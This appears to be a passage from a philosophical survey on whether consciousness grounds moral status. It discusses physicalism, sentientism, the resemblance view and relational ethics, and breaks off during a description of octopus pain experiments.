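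The philosopher John Hawthorne objects that the bottom-up approach would deflate the significance of too many things. Truth presumably has similar properties close to it, and an outside observer might see nothing special about truth. But a man told that his hair is on fire cares whether this is true, not whether it has some similar property that a false statement could have. Geoffrey Lee replies that if a property's significance depends on its nature, someone who knows that nature must be well placed to judge its significance. He also finds it hard to see how the supposed insight from within would work.

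The philosopher Derek Parfit had already considered a view like this in 1995 and rejected it. He thought some questions about personal identity are empty, such as whether you would still exist after teletransportation, but he didn't think the same about questions of consciousness. He imagined an insect or an alien that wriggles after an injury, and supposed that we know everything about its behaviour and nervous system. Even then, he couldn't believe that "it is in great pain" and "it feels nothing" might be two descriptions of the same situation.

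Parfit's protest expresses a conviction that most people share, but it relies on the top-down approach. Physicalists already accept that experience misleads us about its own nature, so they have some reason to distrust the conviction. Someone who is more confident of the conviction than of physicalism can reject physicalism instead. Geoffrey Lee's argument gives them no reason to keep physicalism, because its conclusion holds only if physicalism is true. If property dualism is true, consciousness is one of the basic ingredients of the world, and it would stand out to any scientist who knew what those ingredients were.

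### From explanation to ethics

The argument so far, which is all that Geoffrey Lee defends in the 2012 draft, concerns only whether consciousness marks a deep division in nature. An ethical conclusion also requires assuming that consciousness has special moral importance only if it marks such a division. Lee finds this assumption natural. We think that a zombie's counterpart of pain isn't bad in the way that real pain is because the two are nothing alike. If they were in fact very similar in nature, we would lose that reason.

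But he measures how deep a division is by how much it helps explain causes and effects, which is a doubtful guide to moral importance. Digestion explains much of what animals do, and nobody infers that it matters morally as much as pain. The Martian might know everything that pain causes and still not understand why it is bad. A physicalist could answer that she lacks only our way of thinking about pain, not any fact about it. Even so, besides the argument that someone without experiences can judge how much pain explains, we would need another that she can judge how bad it is.

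If the ethical version is right, an alien's counterpart of pain might matter as much as human pain, even if the alien definitely wasn't conscious. This gives us no reason to care less about human pain.

### Kammerer and Dung on the value of experience

Kammerer defends a conclusion about ethics directly. In a 2022 paper, "Ethics Without Sentience", he argued that consciousness probably has no distinctive role in grounding value or moral status. He assumed that physicalism is true and that introspection, our awareness of our own experiences, misrepresents them. For instance, it makes them seem non-physical. He then offered two arguments:

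- The argument from indeterminacy: if physicalism is true, there are probably many beings for which there is no fact about whether they are conscious. Consciousness can have a distinctive role in ethics only if there usually is such a fact, so it probably has no such role.
- The argument from justification: a main reason for thinking that consciousness has special value is that this seems obvious when we attend to our own pains and pleasures. If introspection misleads us about what these experiences are, we have less reason to trust it about their value.

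Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, rejects both arguments. He claims that physicalists have to accept only moderate indeterminacy, which he considers compatible with consciousness playing a role in moral status. He also sees no reason for physicalists to distrust introspection about value. According to Kammerer, Dung argues that introspection is reliable about some things, such as whether we are in pain or smelling hot chocolate, and that the judgment that pain is bad is also reliable because it doesn't involve any claim about whether pain is physical.

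Dung's claim that the indeterminacy is only moderate depends on ordinary beliefs that, as Kammerer replied, don't seem to settle whether "conscious" refers to F or to N. By Kammerer's account, Dung accepts the other premise, that widespread indeterminacy would deprive consciousness of its moral significance, but this premise is open to doubt. Consent makes a great moral difference to surgery. If most of a surgeon's patients were so drowsy that there was no fact about whether they had consented, consent would matter just as much in the clear cases. Similarly, widespread indeterminacy about consciousness would leave us without an answer in many cases, as Birch argues, but consciousness could still have special importance in the clear ones.

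### Weak and distinctive sentientism

Kammerer also replies that Dung defends a weaker claim than the one he attacked. Weak sentientism holds that, in some cases, consciousness itself contributes to value or moral status. Distinctive sentientism holds that it contributes something that the most similar unconscious states do not. (Strong sentientism holds that nothing but consciousness contributes anything.)

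He explains the difference by comparing it with sexism. A sexist thinks men have rights that women lack. We can reject this without denying that men have rights. Similarly, felt pain could be bad, as weak sentientism allows, even if the most similar unfelt state were equally bad.

The difference matters if, for example, we can protect only one of two robots from damage. They are almost identical, but one would feel pain and the other would be in a similar state without feeling anything. Distinctive sentientism gives us a reason to protect the one that would feel pain, while weak sentientism leaves the choice open.

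A woman with toothache can attend to her pain and find it awful, but she can't attend to an unfelt state to check whether it is any less awful. So even if introspection is completely reliable about how bad her pain is, it can't by itself show that the pain is worse than its closest unfelt counterpart.

Kammerer gives three reasons of his own for doubting our introspective judgments about value. First, the value of pleasure and the badness of pain seem certain, and certainty is easier to undermine than moderate confidence. Finding a mistake in the Bible should shake someone who believes it is infallible, but not someone who believes only that it contains some historical truth. Second, introspection makes us seem to know our experiences immediately. If that is an illusion, it may explain why our judgments about their value seemed so secure. Third, the judgment that pain has a special kind of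 badness attributes something extraordinary to experience, as does the mistaken judgment that experience is non-physical, whereas telling pain from the smell of chocolate does not.

The first two reasons count against certainty that pain is bad, but it can still be reasonable to believe it. The third is less persuasive because it depends on which similarities between judgments we choose to emphasise. Kammerer expects opponents to propose other ways of grouping the judgments, and he doesn't claim to know how much justification introspection loses. His argument supports uncertainty about whether unfelt counterparts of pain matter less than pain, but it doesn't show that they matter equally.

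Kammerer prefers illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. If it doesn't exist, it can't be what gives anyone moral status. *Defending Sentientism* answers that illusionists such as Dennett don't deny that consciousness and suffering exist, but think both differ from what most people and many philosophers suppose. Illusionism would then threaten only the view that moral status requires phenomenal properties in a narrow, philosophical sense. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks illusionism abolishes suffering. But Kammerer thinks his two arguments also apply to the real states that people mistake for phenomenal ones, so his opponents would still have to answer them.

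### Consciousness as the basis of welfare

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Andrew Lee (2025) defends the importance of consciousness without claiming that it is valuable in itself. He distinguishes what makes a being better or worse off from what makes it a welfare subject, meaning a being that can be better or worse off at all. He argues that a being is a welfare subject if and only if it has the capacity for consciousness, so people in dreamless sleep still count. If welfare subjects have moral status, as almost everyone agrees, then every conscious being has it.

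He points out that some questions about welfare make sense only for conscious beings. It is odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are better off than McDonald's. His theory also explains why people stop being welfare subjects when they die, since death ends their capacity for consciousness. He notes that both consciousness and welfare involve a subject, because an experience feels some way to someone and a life goes well or badly for someone.

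Andrew Lee claims that consciousness is what *makes* a being a welfare subject. It would not be enough to say that welfare requires consciousness, because something can be required without being morally important. Perhaps every welfare subject must also be made of atoms, but nobody thinks that matters morally.

One objection is that plants can flourish or wither, so they seem to have welfare without being conscious. He replies that beehives, livers and corporations can also do well or badly, and it's hard to find a principle that includes plants but leaves these out. Limiting welfare to organisms would include bacteria and exclude a conscious machine that felt pain. He adds that we can value plants for their own sake without thinking they have welfare.

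Another objection is that the theory counts an imaginary being called Zero as a welfare subject, although nothing can ever be good or bad for it. Zero can experience only grey and has no pleasures, pains or desires. Andrew Lee thinks Zero has a welfare level of zero in the way that a photon has an electric charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all. He also imagines a row of beings that each have only one kind of experience, ranging from constant pleasure to constant pain, with Zero in the middle. All the others are clearly welfare subjects, and he sees no good reason to exclude Zero. His view is compatible with Birch's view of the animal that experiences only brightness, because Zero could have a welfare level and still have no interests for anyone to give priority to.

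### How well this defence meets the challenges

Andrew Lee thinks his theory is plausible whichever theory of consciousness is true. But it doesn't reduce the indeterminacy that Birch describes, and it could make the consequences worse. Suppose a world contains one human with a welfare level of 10 and one crow, whose level is 4 if it is conscious. Andrew Lee holds that average welfare should include beings at level zero but leave out those with no level. The average is then 7 if the crow is conscious and 10 if it isn't. If there is no fact about whether the crow is conscious, there is no fact about which average is correct. Birch allowed that unconscious beings might have interests of lower priority, but on Andrew Lee's theory an unconscious crow would have no welfare at all.

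The theory's case against deflationary pluralism isn't much stronger. Houseplants and McDonald's lack both consciousness and anything closely resembling it, and death usually destroys both together, so these examples can't show whether welfare depends on consciousness itself or on something that similar states share with it. A better test would be an alien that isn't conscious but has a similar state, which leads it to make plans and protect its injuries. It is far less odd to ask whether such an alien's life is going well than to ask the same about a houseplant or McDonald's.

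Andrew Lee's best reply is that a theory of welfare should identify one property that all welfare subjects share. Geoffrey Lee allows that consciousness and its equally significant relatives may have nothing in common except that each is significant and works somewhat like human consciousness. A theory that only listed these properties would be less satisfying, but that is a weak reason to conclude that nothing can go badly for the alien. If physicalism is true and "conscious" doesn't refer to a single property, Andrew Lee's own theory may not be unified either.

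He has a better answer to Kammerer. He defends a distinctive role for consciousness rather than retreating to weak sentientism, and he doesn't rely on introspection to show that pain is bad. In *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022), he also rejects the charge that favouring conscious beings is like favouring one's own species. But he relies on the intuition that welfare requires a subjective point of view. Kammerer thinks that our concept of consciousness comes from introspection and inherits its mistakes, which would weaken this intuition too.

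A property dualist could accept Andrew Lee's theory with fewer of these difficulties. She doesn't have to choose between F and N, and she can say that an alien without consciousness lacks something fundamental. So although Lee tries to stay neutral between accounts of consciousness, his theory is easier to defend on some than on others.

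## Whether moral concern should depend on resemblance to human experience

We could use a theory of welfare such as Andrew Lee's to identify which beings can be harmed and still not know whether equal harms to two of them matter equally. On the resemblance view, they may not. Suppose explorers find an alien that is definitely conscious and in agony, but whose experience is otherwise almost nothing like ours. Someone who holds the resemblance view thinks the alien has a weaker claim to help than a human in equal agony. Real beings like this alien may exist. According to *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, some extraterrestrial beings are probably conscious, and very different kinds of matter can give rise to consciousness.

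Readers can easily mistake philosophers who hold a weaker view for supporters of the resemblance view. In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Steinbock (1978) argues that human interests count for more than those of rats because humans are morally responsible, can act for the sake of other people's needs, and want to direct their own lives. An alien with utterly strange experiences could have all of these abilities. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, as Sebo explains in *Moral Circle Explosion*, gives a being's interests more weight the more sentience or agency it has, and an alien could have more of both than any human.

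In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik weighs minds partly by how much they resemble ones he already cares about. But he compares only the processes behind pleasure and pain, and he doesn't value likeness to humans for its own sake.

### A threshold and a sliding scale

The resemblance view has two versions. On the threshold version, a being has a moral claim only if its experience is enough like ours, and all beings above the threshold count equally. Steinbock defends a threshold of this kind for intelligence. Singer had pointed out that nobody would give clever people's interests more weight than other people's. Steinbock replies that a minimum level of intelligence can still determine who has a privileged position, even if those above that level are not ranked. Someone could make the same argument about resemblance.

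On the sliding version, a being's claim to moral concern grows with its resemblance to us. Suppose we score resemblance from 0 to 1 and multiply the badness of each experience by the score. Humans score 1 and the aliens score 0.1. If a human's agony and an alien's are equally bad for whoever suffers them, ten alien agonies count as much as one human agony. On this view, a human doctor who has enough painkiller for either one human or nine aliens should treat the human, because nine alien agonies count only 0.9 times as much as one human agony.

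An alien doctor could follow the same rule, measuring resemblance to alien experience. If we are as unlike the aliens as they are unlike us, she gives each alien a score of 1 and each human a score of 0.1. Under this rule, she should treat one alien before nine humans.

The two doctors disagree unless one group of patients is at least ten times as large as the other. If the resemblance were 0.01, the larger group would have to be a hundred times as large for them to agree. So the less alike two species are, the more often each doctor will put her own patients first, and the rule gives them no way to settle their disagreement.

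Moral rules sometimes allow different people to put different individuals first. Two mothers may each save their own child from a fire, and neither has made a mistake. A defender of the resemblance view could say that a human doctor and an alien doctor similarly have special duties to beings like themselves. But a mother can save her own child first without believing that the child has a stronger claim to rescue than the child next door, and a firefighter would have no reason to prefer either. Under the resemblance view, a third doctor from a species equally unlike humans and aliens would have to give human and alien patients equal weight. The strength of the alien's claim would then depend on which doctor was judging it.

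Steinbock also thinks that giving children priority over dogs needs a better justification than loyalty to one's own. She allows that a Catholic charity may feed hungry Catholics first, but notes that we would admire one that fed all children in the order they arrived. She thinks we would not admire someone who fed starving children and starving dogs in the order they arrived.

A defender could instead make human experience the standard for everyone. The alien doctor should then put humans first too, so the ranking no longer reverses. But the defender has to explain why the alien doctor should judge her own patients by how much they resemble a species on another planet. The defender might appeal to what "suffering" means, what people care about, or what they can understand.

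### What "suffering" means

People learn the word "suffering" from states such as toothache, grief and panic. If the similarity account is right about "conscious", something like it may be right about "suffering", so that the word applies to another creature's state only if that state is enough like these. A moral requirement to prevent suffering would then give us no reason to prevent a state that was too different.

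Making moral concern depend on resemblance to human experience is less callous than it sounds. Nobody worries about a whistling kettle, and the obvious explanation is that hardly anything in a kettle resembles what happens in a person who screams. Without some limit of this kind, it is hard to explain why a thermostat isn't unhappy when the room is cold.

However, the argument supports only a threshold. A penguin is a less typical bird than a sparrow, but it is still fully a bird, and a law that protects birds protects penguins as much as sparrows. Similarly, a state might be an unusual example of suffering and still fully be suffering. A defender would need another argument to show that less typical suffering matters less.

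The threshold also depends on whose language we speak. The aliens learned their word from their own states, and it may not apply to ours. If a human tells an alien that what it feels isn't suffering, the alien can accept this as a fact about English and still want a painkiller. Similarly, if "meal" meant only human food, a horse without hay would still starve even though it wasn't missing a meal.

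A defender might answer that we also learned "wanting" and "bad for it" from our own case, so we have no neutral words for the alien's trouble. If so, we should not have said that the alien was in agony. But then the defender is claiming that nothing bad is happening to the alien, rather than that its agony has little weight. That might be true of a being with almost nothing in common with us, but it is much harder to believe of one that guards its wounds and pleads for relief.

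### What people care about on reflection

Tomasik thinks people have to choose what to count as suffering, because "suffering" has no single correct boundary. He doesn't think scientists could discover how much a creature suffers the way they can discover its mass. But the choice of what to count isn't arbitrary for a thoughtful person. Most people want to give similar concern to things that differ only in trivial ways, and they correct their first reactions. They may flinch when someone stabs a lifelike doll and have no sympathy for a cockroach, then decide that the doll feels nothing and that the cockroach might feel something.

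Resemblance matters to Tomasik because simple definitions of what we care about seem to include too much. For example, someone might care only about beings that notice their own emotions. Tomasik answers with a short program that checks whether its "mood" is set to "sad" and, if so, selects the action "cry". The program does, in a way, consult its own state, but hardly anyone would feel sorry for it. He thinks a human's sadness matters more because of everything else that goes on with it.

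He therefore doubts that the value of a mind depends on any one feature. He thinks that if we took away a person's capacities one by one, beginning with language, we would care less at each stage but would find no stage at which all the value vanished. He suggests that simpler minds count for less because they have fewer of these features. By his illustrative numbers, which he says he made up, a dog might count for at least half as much as a human, a chicken at least a quarter, and an insect at least 1/150. Even at that minimum, a thousand insects would count for more than six humans. Anyone who adopted such a scale would have to care far more about insects than most people do.

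Tomasik also describes a range of attitudes. At the parochial end, a brain matters only if it works very much as a human brain does. At the cosmopolitan end, much simpler processes matter a little if they resemble parts of what makes humans feel emotions. The parochial end is close to the resemblance view, and Tomasik's weights for animals put him some distance from that end. But he doesn't think that extending concern to more things is always better, because people have a limited amount of it, and concern for the currents in a stream leaves less for animals that are being eaten alive.

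The disagreement between the two doctors is not a problem for someone who shares Tomasik's view. If moral concern depends on what each doctor cares about after reflection, they may disagree because they care about different things, without either overlooking a fact about the patients.

Few people would probably still care about resemblance as such after thinking it over. Suppose a doctor warns you that tonight you will have an attack of a kind no human has ever had. It will feel nothing like a headache, nausea or fear, but you will find it as unbearable as the worst migraine. You would want relief as much as you would for the migraine, because you care how bad the attack will be for you, and its unfamiliarity is no comfort.

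One could reply that the attack would still happen to a human being, but that appeals to who has the experience rather than what it is like. Someone might also consider the case carefully and find that likeness still matters to her when the victim is a stranger. Nothing in Tomasik's approach would show that she was wrong or give the rest of us a reason to agree with her.

### What people are able to understand

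A nurse can act for the good of a toddler with earache because she knows roughly what earache is like. It is harder to see how she could act for the good of a creature if she had no idea what anything was like for it. This suggests an argument for the resemblance view:

1. To give a being's interests their proper weight, we have to grasp what is good or bad from its point of view.
2. We can take up another point of view only if it is fairly similar to our own.
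3. So the less a being's experience resembles ours, the less weight its interests can have for us.

Nagel's essay on bats supports the second step. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic or catching insects in her mouth, but she learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does. She has no sense like the bat's sonar to build on.

Nagel did not conclude that the bat's experience is less real or rich than ours. He imagined Martians who tried to work out what it was like to be human and failed because their minds were too different. If they decided that there was nothing definite it was like to be human, we would know they were wrong. The same reasoning applies to moral weight, since human grief would matter no less if the Martians could not understand it.

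The first step is also too strong. A vet can tell from a bat's behavior and injuries that a broken wing is very bad for it, without knowing how the pain feels. She needs a reasonable estimate of how bad it is. When a creature is very unlike us, our estimate may be poor, but it could be too low as easily as too high.

In section 281 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks that we can say something has sensations or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. He means resemblance in behaviour, and he is concerned with when it makes sense to talk of sensations, not whose sensations matter more.

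In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) considers "conscious exotica", conscious beings that are extremely different from any life on Earth. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that a word for a purely private sensation would have no use, because no one else could judge whether a speaker had applied it correctly. On this view, words about consciousness get their meaning only from what we can share, such as bodies, brains and behaviour. Shanahan therefore thinks it is a mistake to suppose that an exotic being might have an inner life that is a fact but forever hidden from us.

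If he is right, we can't make sense of an agony that could never show itself in any public way. That rules out examples of such agony, but it doesn't help the resemblance view with our alien, which avoids what hurts it and tries to get help. Its behavior gives us something public to go on. Once we have good reason to say that it is in agony, nothing in Shanahan's argument implies that we should multiply the agony by 0.1.

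The octopus shows why our understanding of a being's experience is a bad measure of its claim to moral concern. A 2021 scientific review reported, with high confidence, that octopuses show seven of eight signs of sentience. In 2022, the British Parliament passed a law recognising octopuses as sentient, and protesters opposed a planned octopus farm. Divers also described what they had seen, and Godfrey-Smith, after ten years of watching octopuses, had no real doubt that they are conscious. Shanahan points out that attitudes changed because people learned about the animals' behaviour and nervous systems, and that nobody had to enter an octopus's mind.

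People came to understand octopuses better during those years, but the animals did not become more like humans. It is more natural to say that octopuses had a claim to moral concern all along, and that people were slow to recognise it, than to say that people strengthened the claim by studying them.

There may be beings we could never understand, however patiently we tried. Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds* describes Shanahan's later attempt to work out which ideas of a mind without a body make sense to creatures like us, who have bodies and live in societies. At the edge of these ideas he places a "void of inscrutability". We might have no idea how to help a being in that void, but that would not show that it had nothing at stake.

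### Equal interests and unequal weights

Singer's principle of equal consideration, that we should give equal interests equal weight whoever has them, is the most direct challenge to the resemblance view. Sebo illustrates it with a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse. A follower of Singer may save the elephant because it would suffer more, but not because elephant suffering matters more than the same amount of mouse suffering.

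Andrew Lee defines equal interests as those that make an equal difference to their owners' welfare. If one pain lowers a human's welfare by five units and another lowers an octopus's by five, the human and the octopus have an equal interest in avoiding them. He then sets out Singer's case against speciesism, the view that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other species:

1. Equal interests matter equally.
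2. If speciesism is true, human interests matter more than the equal interests of other animals.
3. So speciesism is false.

As he points out, the same argument applies to racism, sexism and any other view that gives one group's interests more weight than another's equal interests. It also applies to the sliding version of the resemblance view, which gives the human's interest in the painkiller ten times the weight of the alien's, even though the two interests are equal by assumption.

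A defender would have to reject the first premise. Lee mentions two reasons to doubt it that have nothing to do with animals. Some people think deserved suffering matters less than undeserved suffering, and others think helping those who are worse off matters more. But these exceptions concern what someone has done or how badly her life is going, not whether she resembles a human, and the alien doctor could accept them without changing her mind about which species comes first.

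A defender might also doubt that pains in such different minds can be equal, since we have no common unit for measuring them. Lee replies that without some notion of equal interests, speciesism makes no sense. The same is true of the sliding scale, because we can't count an alien's agony at a tenth of its badness without some idea of how bad it is.

Kagan turns the argument against Singer, who gives weight to the interests of sentient beings and none to those of anything else. Kagan calls this view sentientism and argues that it is no less a prejudice than speciesism. He says most people find it obvious that sentience matters, but most also find it obvious that being human matters.

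Lee answers that a speciesist gives less weight to interests that clearly exist, while a sentientist can deny that an unconscious thing has any interests to weigh. Almost everyone accepts that some animals, such as ostriches and orangutans, have interests. Some philosophers think that plants or companies have them too, but there is no unconscious thing that almost everyone agrees has interests. So sentientism is best understood as a claim about which beings have interests, and it need not conflict with equal consideration. Lee doesn't take this to prove that sentientism is true, only that the argument against speciesism doesn't apply to it.

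The sliding version of the resemblance view is on the wrong side of this distinction because it discounts interests that the alien clearly has. The threshold version could avoid this problem by claiming that beings below the threshold have no interests. But Lee notes that defenders of a similar claim, that only humans have interests, would have to deny that anyone has ever harmed a dog. A high threshold of resemblance would likewise imply that an alien below it could not be harmed, even if it clearly suffered. A defender can avoid this implication only by setting the threshold low enough to include every being with good or bad experiences, which makes the view hard to distinguish from sentientism.

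Steinbock rejects equal consideration for a different reason. Singer agrees that a normal human life may be more valuable than an animal's, but not that human suffering counts for more. Steinbock doubts that he can separate the two. She argues that we value human lives for what people can do with them, and that people in severe pain can't do much, so we should count human suffering as worse too. This is a reason to think that pain often does a human more harm. Singer could count the human's interest in avoiding that extra harm and still give equal interests equal weight. Steinbock's argument also gives no reason to discount the suffering of an alien whose pain keeps it from carrying out its own plans.

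### Which resemblances should count

Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so we learn little from the resemblance view until we know which likenesses count. Tomasik illustrates how a person might unconsciously score minds, using weights that he doesn't defend. Being human adds 2 points, having desires 1.5, being intelligent 1, having eyes 0.7, being able to scream 0.5, and learning from reward 0.3. A typical human scores 6 on these six criteria alone. An octopus meets every criterion except being human and being able to scream, so it scores 3.5, or 58% of the human total.

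If we drop the points for being human, which don't measure experience, the human total falls to 4 while the octopus keeps its 3.5. The octopus then scores 88% of the human total, though nothing about it has changed. Dropping the points for the scream as well would make the two equal. Anyone who uses a scale like this has to defend each item, and can't do so just by saying that humans have it, because the alien doctor would dispute that reason.

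Shanahan notes in *The Space of Possible Minds* that several aspects of consciousness occur together in humans but might occur separately in other minds. For instance, engineers might one day build a machine that is aware of its surroundings but cannot suffer. The machine might resemble a human more than an oyster does in almost every respect, yet need less protection than the oyster if oysters can feel pain.

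Shanahan considers chatbots an extreme case. A chatbot can converse much like a human, but he describes what lies behind the conversation as "radically exotic". Its core is a program that predicts the next word, and he thinks of it as playing a set of possible characters at once. A user can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and take it in another direction. An octopus can't hold a conversation, but it has nerve cells and a body it tries to protect. Which of the two resembles us more depends on whether speech or a vulnerable body matters more, and we would need a standard other than resemblance to decide that.

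"Human experience" could mean a typical adult's experience or that of any human. A newborn, a woman who has been deaf and blind from birth and a man with advanced dementia all have human experience, but it may differ greatly from a typical adult's. If moral concern increases with resemblance to a typical adult's experience, an equal pain counts for less in each of these people, which hardly anyone would accept. If the standard is broad enough to include all humans, it will probably include many animals, because a newborn's experience may be no more like an adult's than a chimpanzee's is.

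Steinbock faces a similar difficulty, since some humans lack the capacities that she thinks give humans priority. She suggests that when we meet someone with a severe intellectual disability, we think, "That could be me." In her view, it makes sense to think that we might have been born with such a disability, but not that we might have been born monkeys. Steinbock admits that this is a matter of feeling, and she is unsure how much moral importance it has. The feeling also fits the resemblance view poorly, because it depends on what might have happened to us and not on how similar our experiences are to the other person's.

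Perhaps the only resemblance that matters is in valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. An alien's agony may be unlike ours in every other way, but it feels bad, and that is why we want to prevent our own. On this view, a human doctor and an alien doctor would agree about whom to treat, because agony feels bad to whoever has it, whichever species is the standard of comparison. Someone who accepts this can still say that moral concern depends on resemblance, but humans have no special place in the comparison. We could state the view without mentioning them, by saying that bad feelings matter wherever they occur.

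This reply keeps what is plausible in the resemblance view, but it has difficulties. Chalmers's Vulcan has no valenced experience and still seems to matter. It may also be unclear whether a very strange state has valence at all. Tomasik considers a video game character that runs away when someone shoots at it. One could claim that it loves being shot and runs away to make each bullet last longer, but that interpretation is far more strained than the ordinary one. His method is sensible, but it requires us to make sense of a creature's behaviour, and with some creatures we might not be able to. We would then be unsure whether the creature felt anything bad, which is different from being sure that it did and giving that feeling a tenth of its normal weight.

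### Moral standing that comes from relationships

Some philosophers deny that what we owe a being depends on what is going on inside it, an assumption Singer shares with most defenders of the resemblance view. Sebo mentions views on which a being has moral standing only in relation to particular agents in particular situations. Parents, for example, have duties to their own children that they don't have to other children with the same capacities. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who write about the moral standing of robots, start from how people live with a being and respond to it rather than from its properties.

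Relational accounts differ from the resemblance view because they base moral concern on relationships. A family may treat an old dog as a member without having any opinion about how closely the dog's experience resembles their own. On a purely relational account, the dog might even have a stronger claim on the family than a human stranger does.

Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, criticises what she calls moral individualism, the idea that how a creature should be treated depends only on its individual capacities, such as the capacity to suffer. She thinks that being human, or being an animal, matters in itself. In one of her examples, taken from the philosopher Cora Diamond, parents discover that their child has been making fun of a person with an intellectual disability, who doesn't understand the cruelty. The parents are especially outraged, and Crary thinks they are right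 to be. She says a moral individualist can't explain this, because on that view the person's lack of understanding could only weaken his claims.

Crary also discusses corpses. Most people think it wrong to disfigure a dead body for no reason, even if nobody who cared about the dead person would ever find out. A corpse has no experience to compare with ours, so this example clearly shows how Crary's view differs from the resemblance view.

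Crary's argument starts from Wittgenstein's view of the mind. She thinks there is a necessary connection between pain and the ways people express it. We can't make sense of the idea that a woman sitting quietly with a book is in excruciating pain unless she is making an effort to hide it. Children learn what pain is by learning to recognise groans and grimaces as things that call for a response. Crary concludes that we need some sense of what matters in another person's life before we can see what is in her mind, and she takes this to be what Wittgenstein meant by "an attitude towards a soul". The same applies to animals, whose expressions we learn to read one kind of animal at a time.

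This reverses the usual order, in which we first find out what a creature feels and then decide what we owe it. It describes well how people come to know a dog, but it is less helpful with an alien whose distress looks like nothing we have learned to recognise. Crary could say that we should learn to recognise its distress, as we did with animals, but we need a reason to try before we have learned. The most likely reason is that the alien may be suffering, which a moral individualist would also give.

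A purely relational account has more trouble here, because a being that nobody has met has no relationships with us. The pain of an alien in agony, alone on a distant planet, would presumably be just as bad as if friendly visitors were nearby. Relationships can also be unjust. For centuries, slave owners lived alongside people whose claims they ignored, and their customs did not weaken those claims. Crary can explain why the owners were wrong, because she holds that a proper attitude to other people reveals something real about them. This is harder to explain if moral standing consists only in how a community treats a being.

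### Why people sympathise more with similar creatures

Much of the resemblance view's appeal may come from how human sympathy works. In an online survey that Aurélien Miralles and colleagues published in 2019, about 3,500 people looked at pairs of photographs of organisms. Some chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better (empathy), and others chose the one whose life they would save first (compassion). Empathy fell sharply with the time since an organism's ancestors separated from ours, then stayed low for the most distant organisms. Compassion followed much the same pattern.

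Tomasik suggests that people empathise most easily with minds about as complex as their own. He can feel a little sympathy for a program of his that is only a few lines long if he imagines being it. But he thinks nearly all of this sympathy is a mistake, because he is adding hopes and worries that the program doesn't have. The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who imagines being an octopus and finds nothing familiar may feel no sympathy, even if the octopus feels a great deal.

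The survey does not show that the resemblance view is false. People can be naturally inclined to believe something true, and closely related species may really be more likely to have feelings like ours. The participants also judged photographs, so they may have responded more to faces and fur than to what they thought the animals experience. Evolutionary distance between species is also only a rough guide to how similar their experiences are, since distant relatives can evolve similar abilities independently.

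The survey weakens the argument that resemblance matters because a chimpanzee's pain seems to matter more than an equal pain in an octopus. If people would have this intuition whether or not resemblance mattered, it isn't much evidence. Sebo also warns that because we ask about moral standing from a human point of view, we risk overvaluing whatever humans happen to have. People have often drawn arbitrary lines of this kind between races and sexes. He applies the warning to sentience too, so it doesn't count only against the resemblance view.

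Steinbock is reluctant to dismiss such feelings. She would feel guilty if she fed her own dog and let a child she didn't know go hungry, even if she loved the dog more. But she recalls that Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, because he thought he was stealing from Jim's owner. She concludes that a strong feeling is a reason to look for a justification but can't replace one.

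The survey affects the three arguments for the resemblance view differently. It has no bearing on what "suffering" means. It may help explain why we find some minds so hard to understand, but it gives us no reason to count their suffering for less. The results matter more if, as Tomasik thinks, morality depends on what people care about, since they describe what people care about before thinking much about it. But a survey of first reactions can't show whether people would still care in the same way after learning what drives their sympathy.

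## Resemblance to humans as evidence of consciousness

People who sympathise more with a chimpanzee than with an octopus can defend this by saying that the chimpanzee is more likely to feel pain, because it is more like us. This treats resemblance as evidence of pain and doesn't imply that the chimpanzee's pain matters more, so someone can accept it while rejecting the view that moral concern should depend on resemblance itself. Similarly, a doctor can treat a rash as evidence of measles without thinking that the rash makes measles dangerous.

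### The argument from analogy

Nobody can observe another person's experiences directly. The traditional account of how we know about them is the argument from analogy. A woman might reason as follows about her neighbour:

1. When something burns her, she feels pain, pulls away and cries out.
2. Her neighbour has a body like hers, and he also pulls away and cries out when something burns him.
3. So he probably feels pain too.

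*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that early judgements about pain in invertebrates rested on the same argument. It also warns that researchers who call a stimulus painful, and then count an animal's response to it as evidence of pain, have assumed what they set out to show.

A woman who infers from her own pain that her neighbour can feel pain is arguing from a single case. Someone who opened one of a million boxes and found a ring would have little reason to expect rings in the rest. The woman has more reason for her inference, because she and her neighbour belong to the same species and their nervous systems developed in the same way. It would be strange if the same kind of nervous system produced pain in her and nothing in him. But this support weakens as animals become less like us, and we don't know which similarities matter. An octopus may broadcast information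 across its nervous system much as we do, but its brain tissue is of a different kind.

Resemblance to a conscious being is some evidence of consciousness, but a lack of resemblance is evidence against it only if the missing feature is necessary for consciousness. Someone who had seen only birds fly might treat feathers as a sign that an animal can fly, and she would usually be right, but she would be wrong to conclude that bats can't fly because they lack feathers. People who look only for human features could overlook unfamiliar minds in the same way.

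*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* objects to crediting other species with smaller amounts of our own mental properties. It uses the example of cephalopods, whose nervous systems evolved separately from ours and have a very different structure. These differences are a good reason to doubt that we can learn what an octopus's life is like by imagining a dimmer human one. They are less of a problem for narrower questions, such as whether an injury affects an octopus in the same ways that a painful injury affects a mammal.

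### Acid and anaesthetic in octopuses

Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, tested this narrower question with a method that researchers had developed for mammals. A mammal in lasting pain learns to avoid the place where it felt the pain and to prefer a place where it felt relief. Crook used pygmy octopuses and a tank with two chambers, one with spotted walls and one with striped walls. The first experiment went like this:

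1. Each octopus explored the tank for 15 minutes, and Crook recorded which chamber it preferred.
2. The next day she sedated it, injected salt water into one arm, and later shut it in the chamber it liked less for 20 minutes.
3. She sedated it again and injected another arm, this time with dilute acetic acid for some octopuses and salt water for the rest. After it recovered, she shut it in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes.
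4. Between five and six hours later, it explored the whole tank again.

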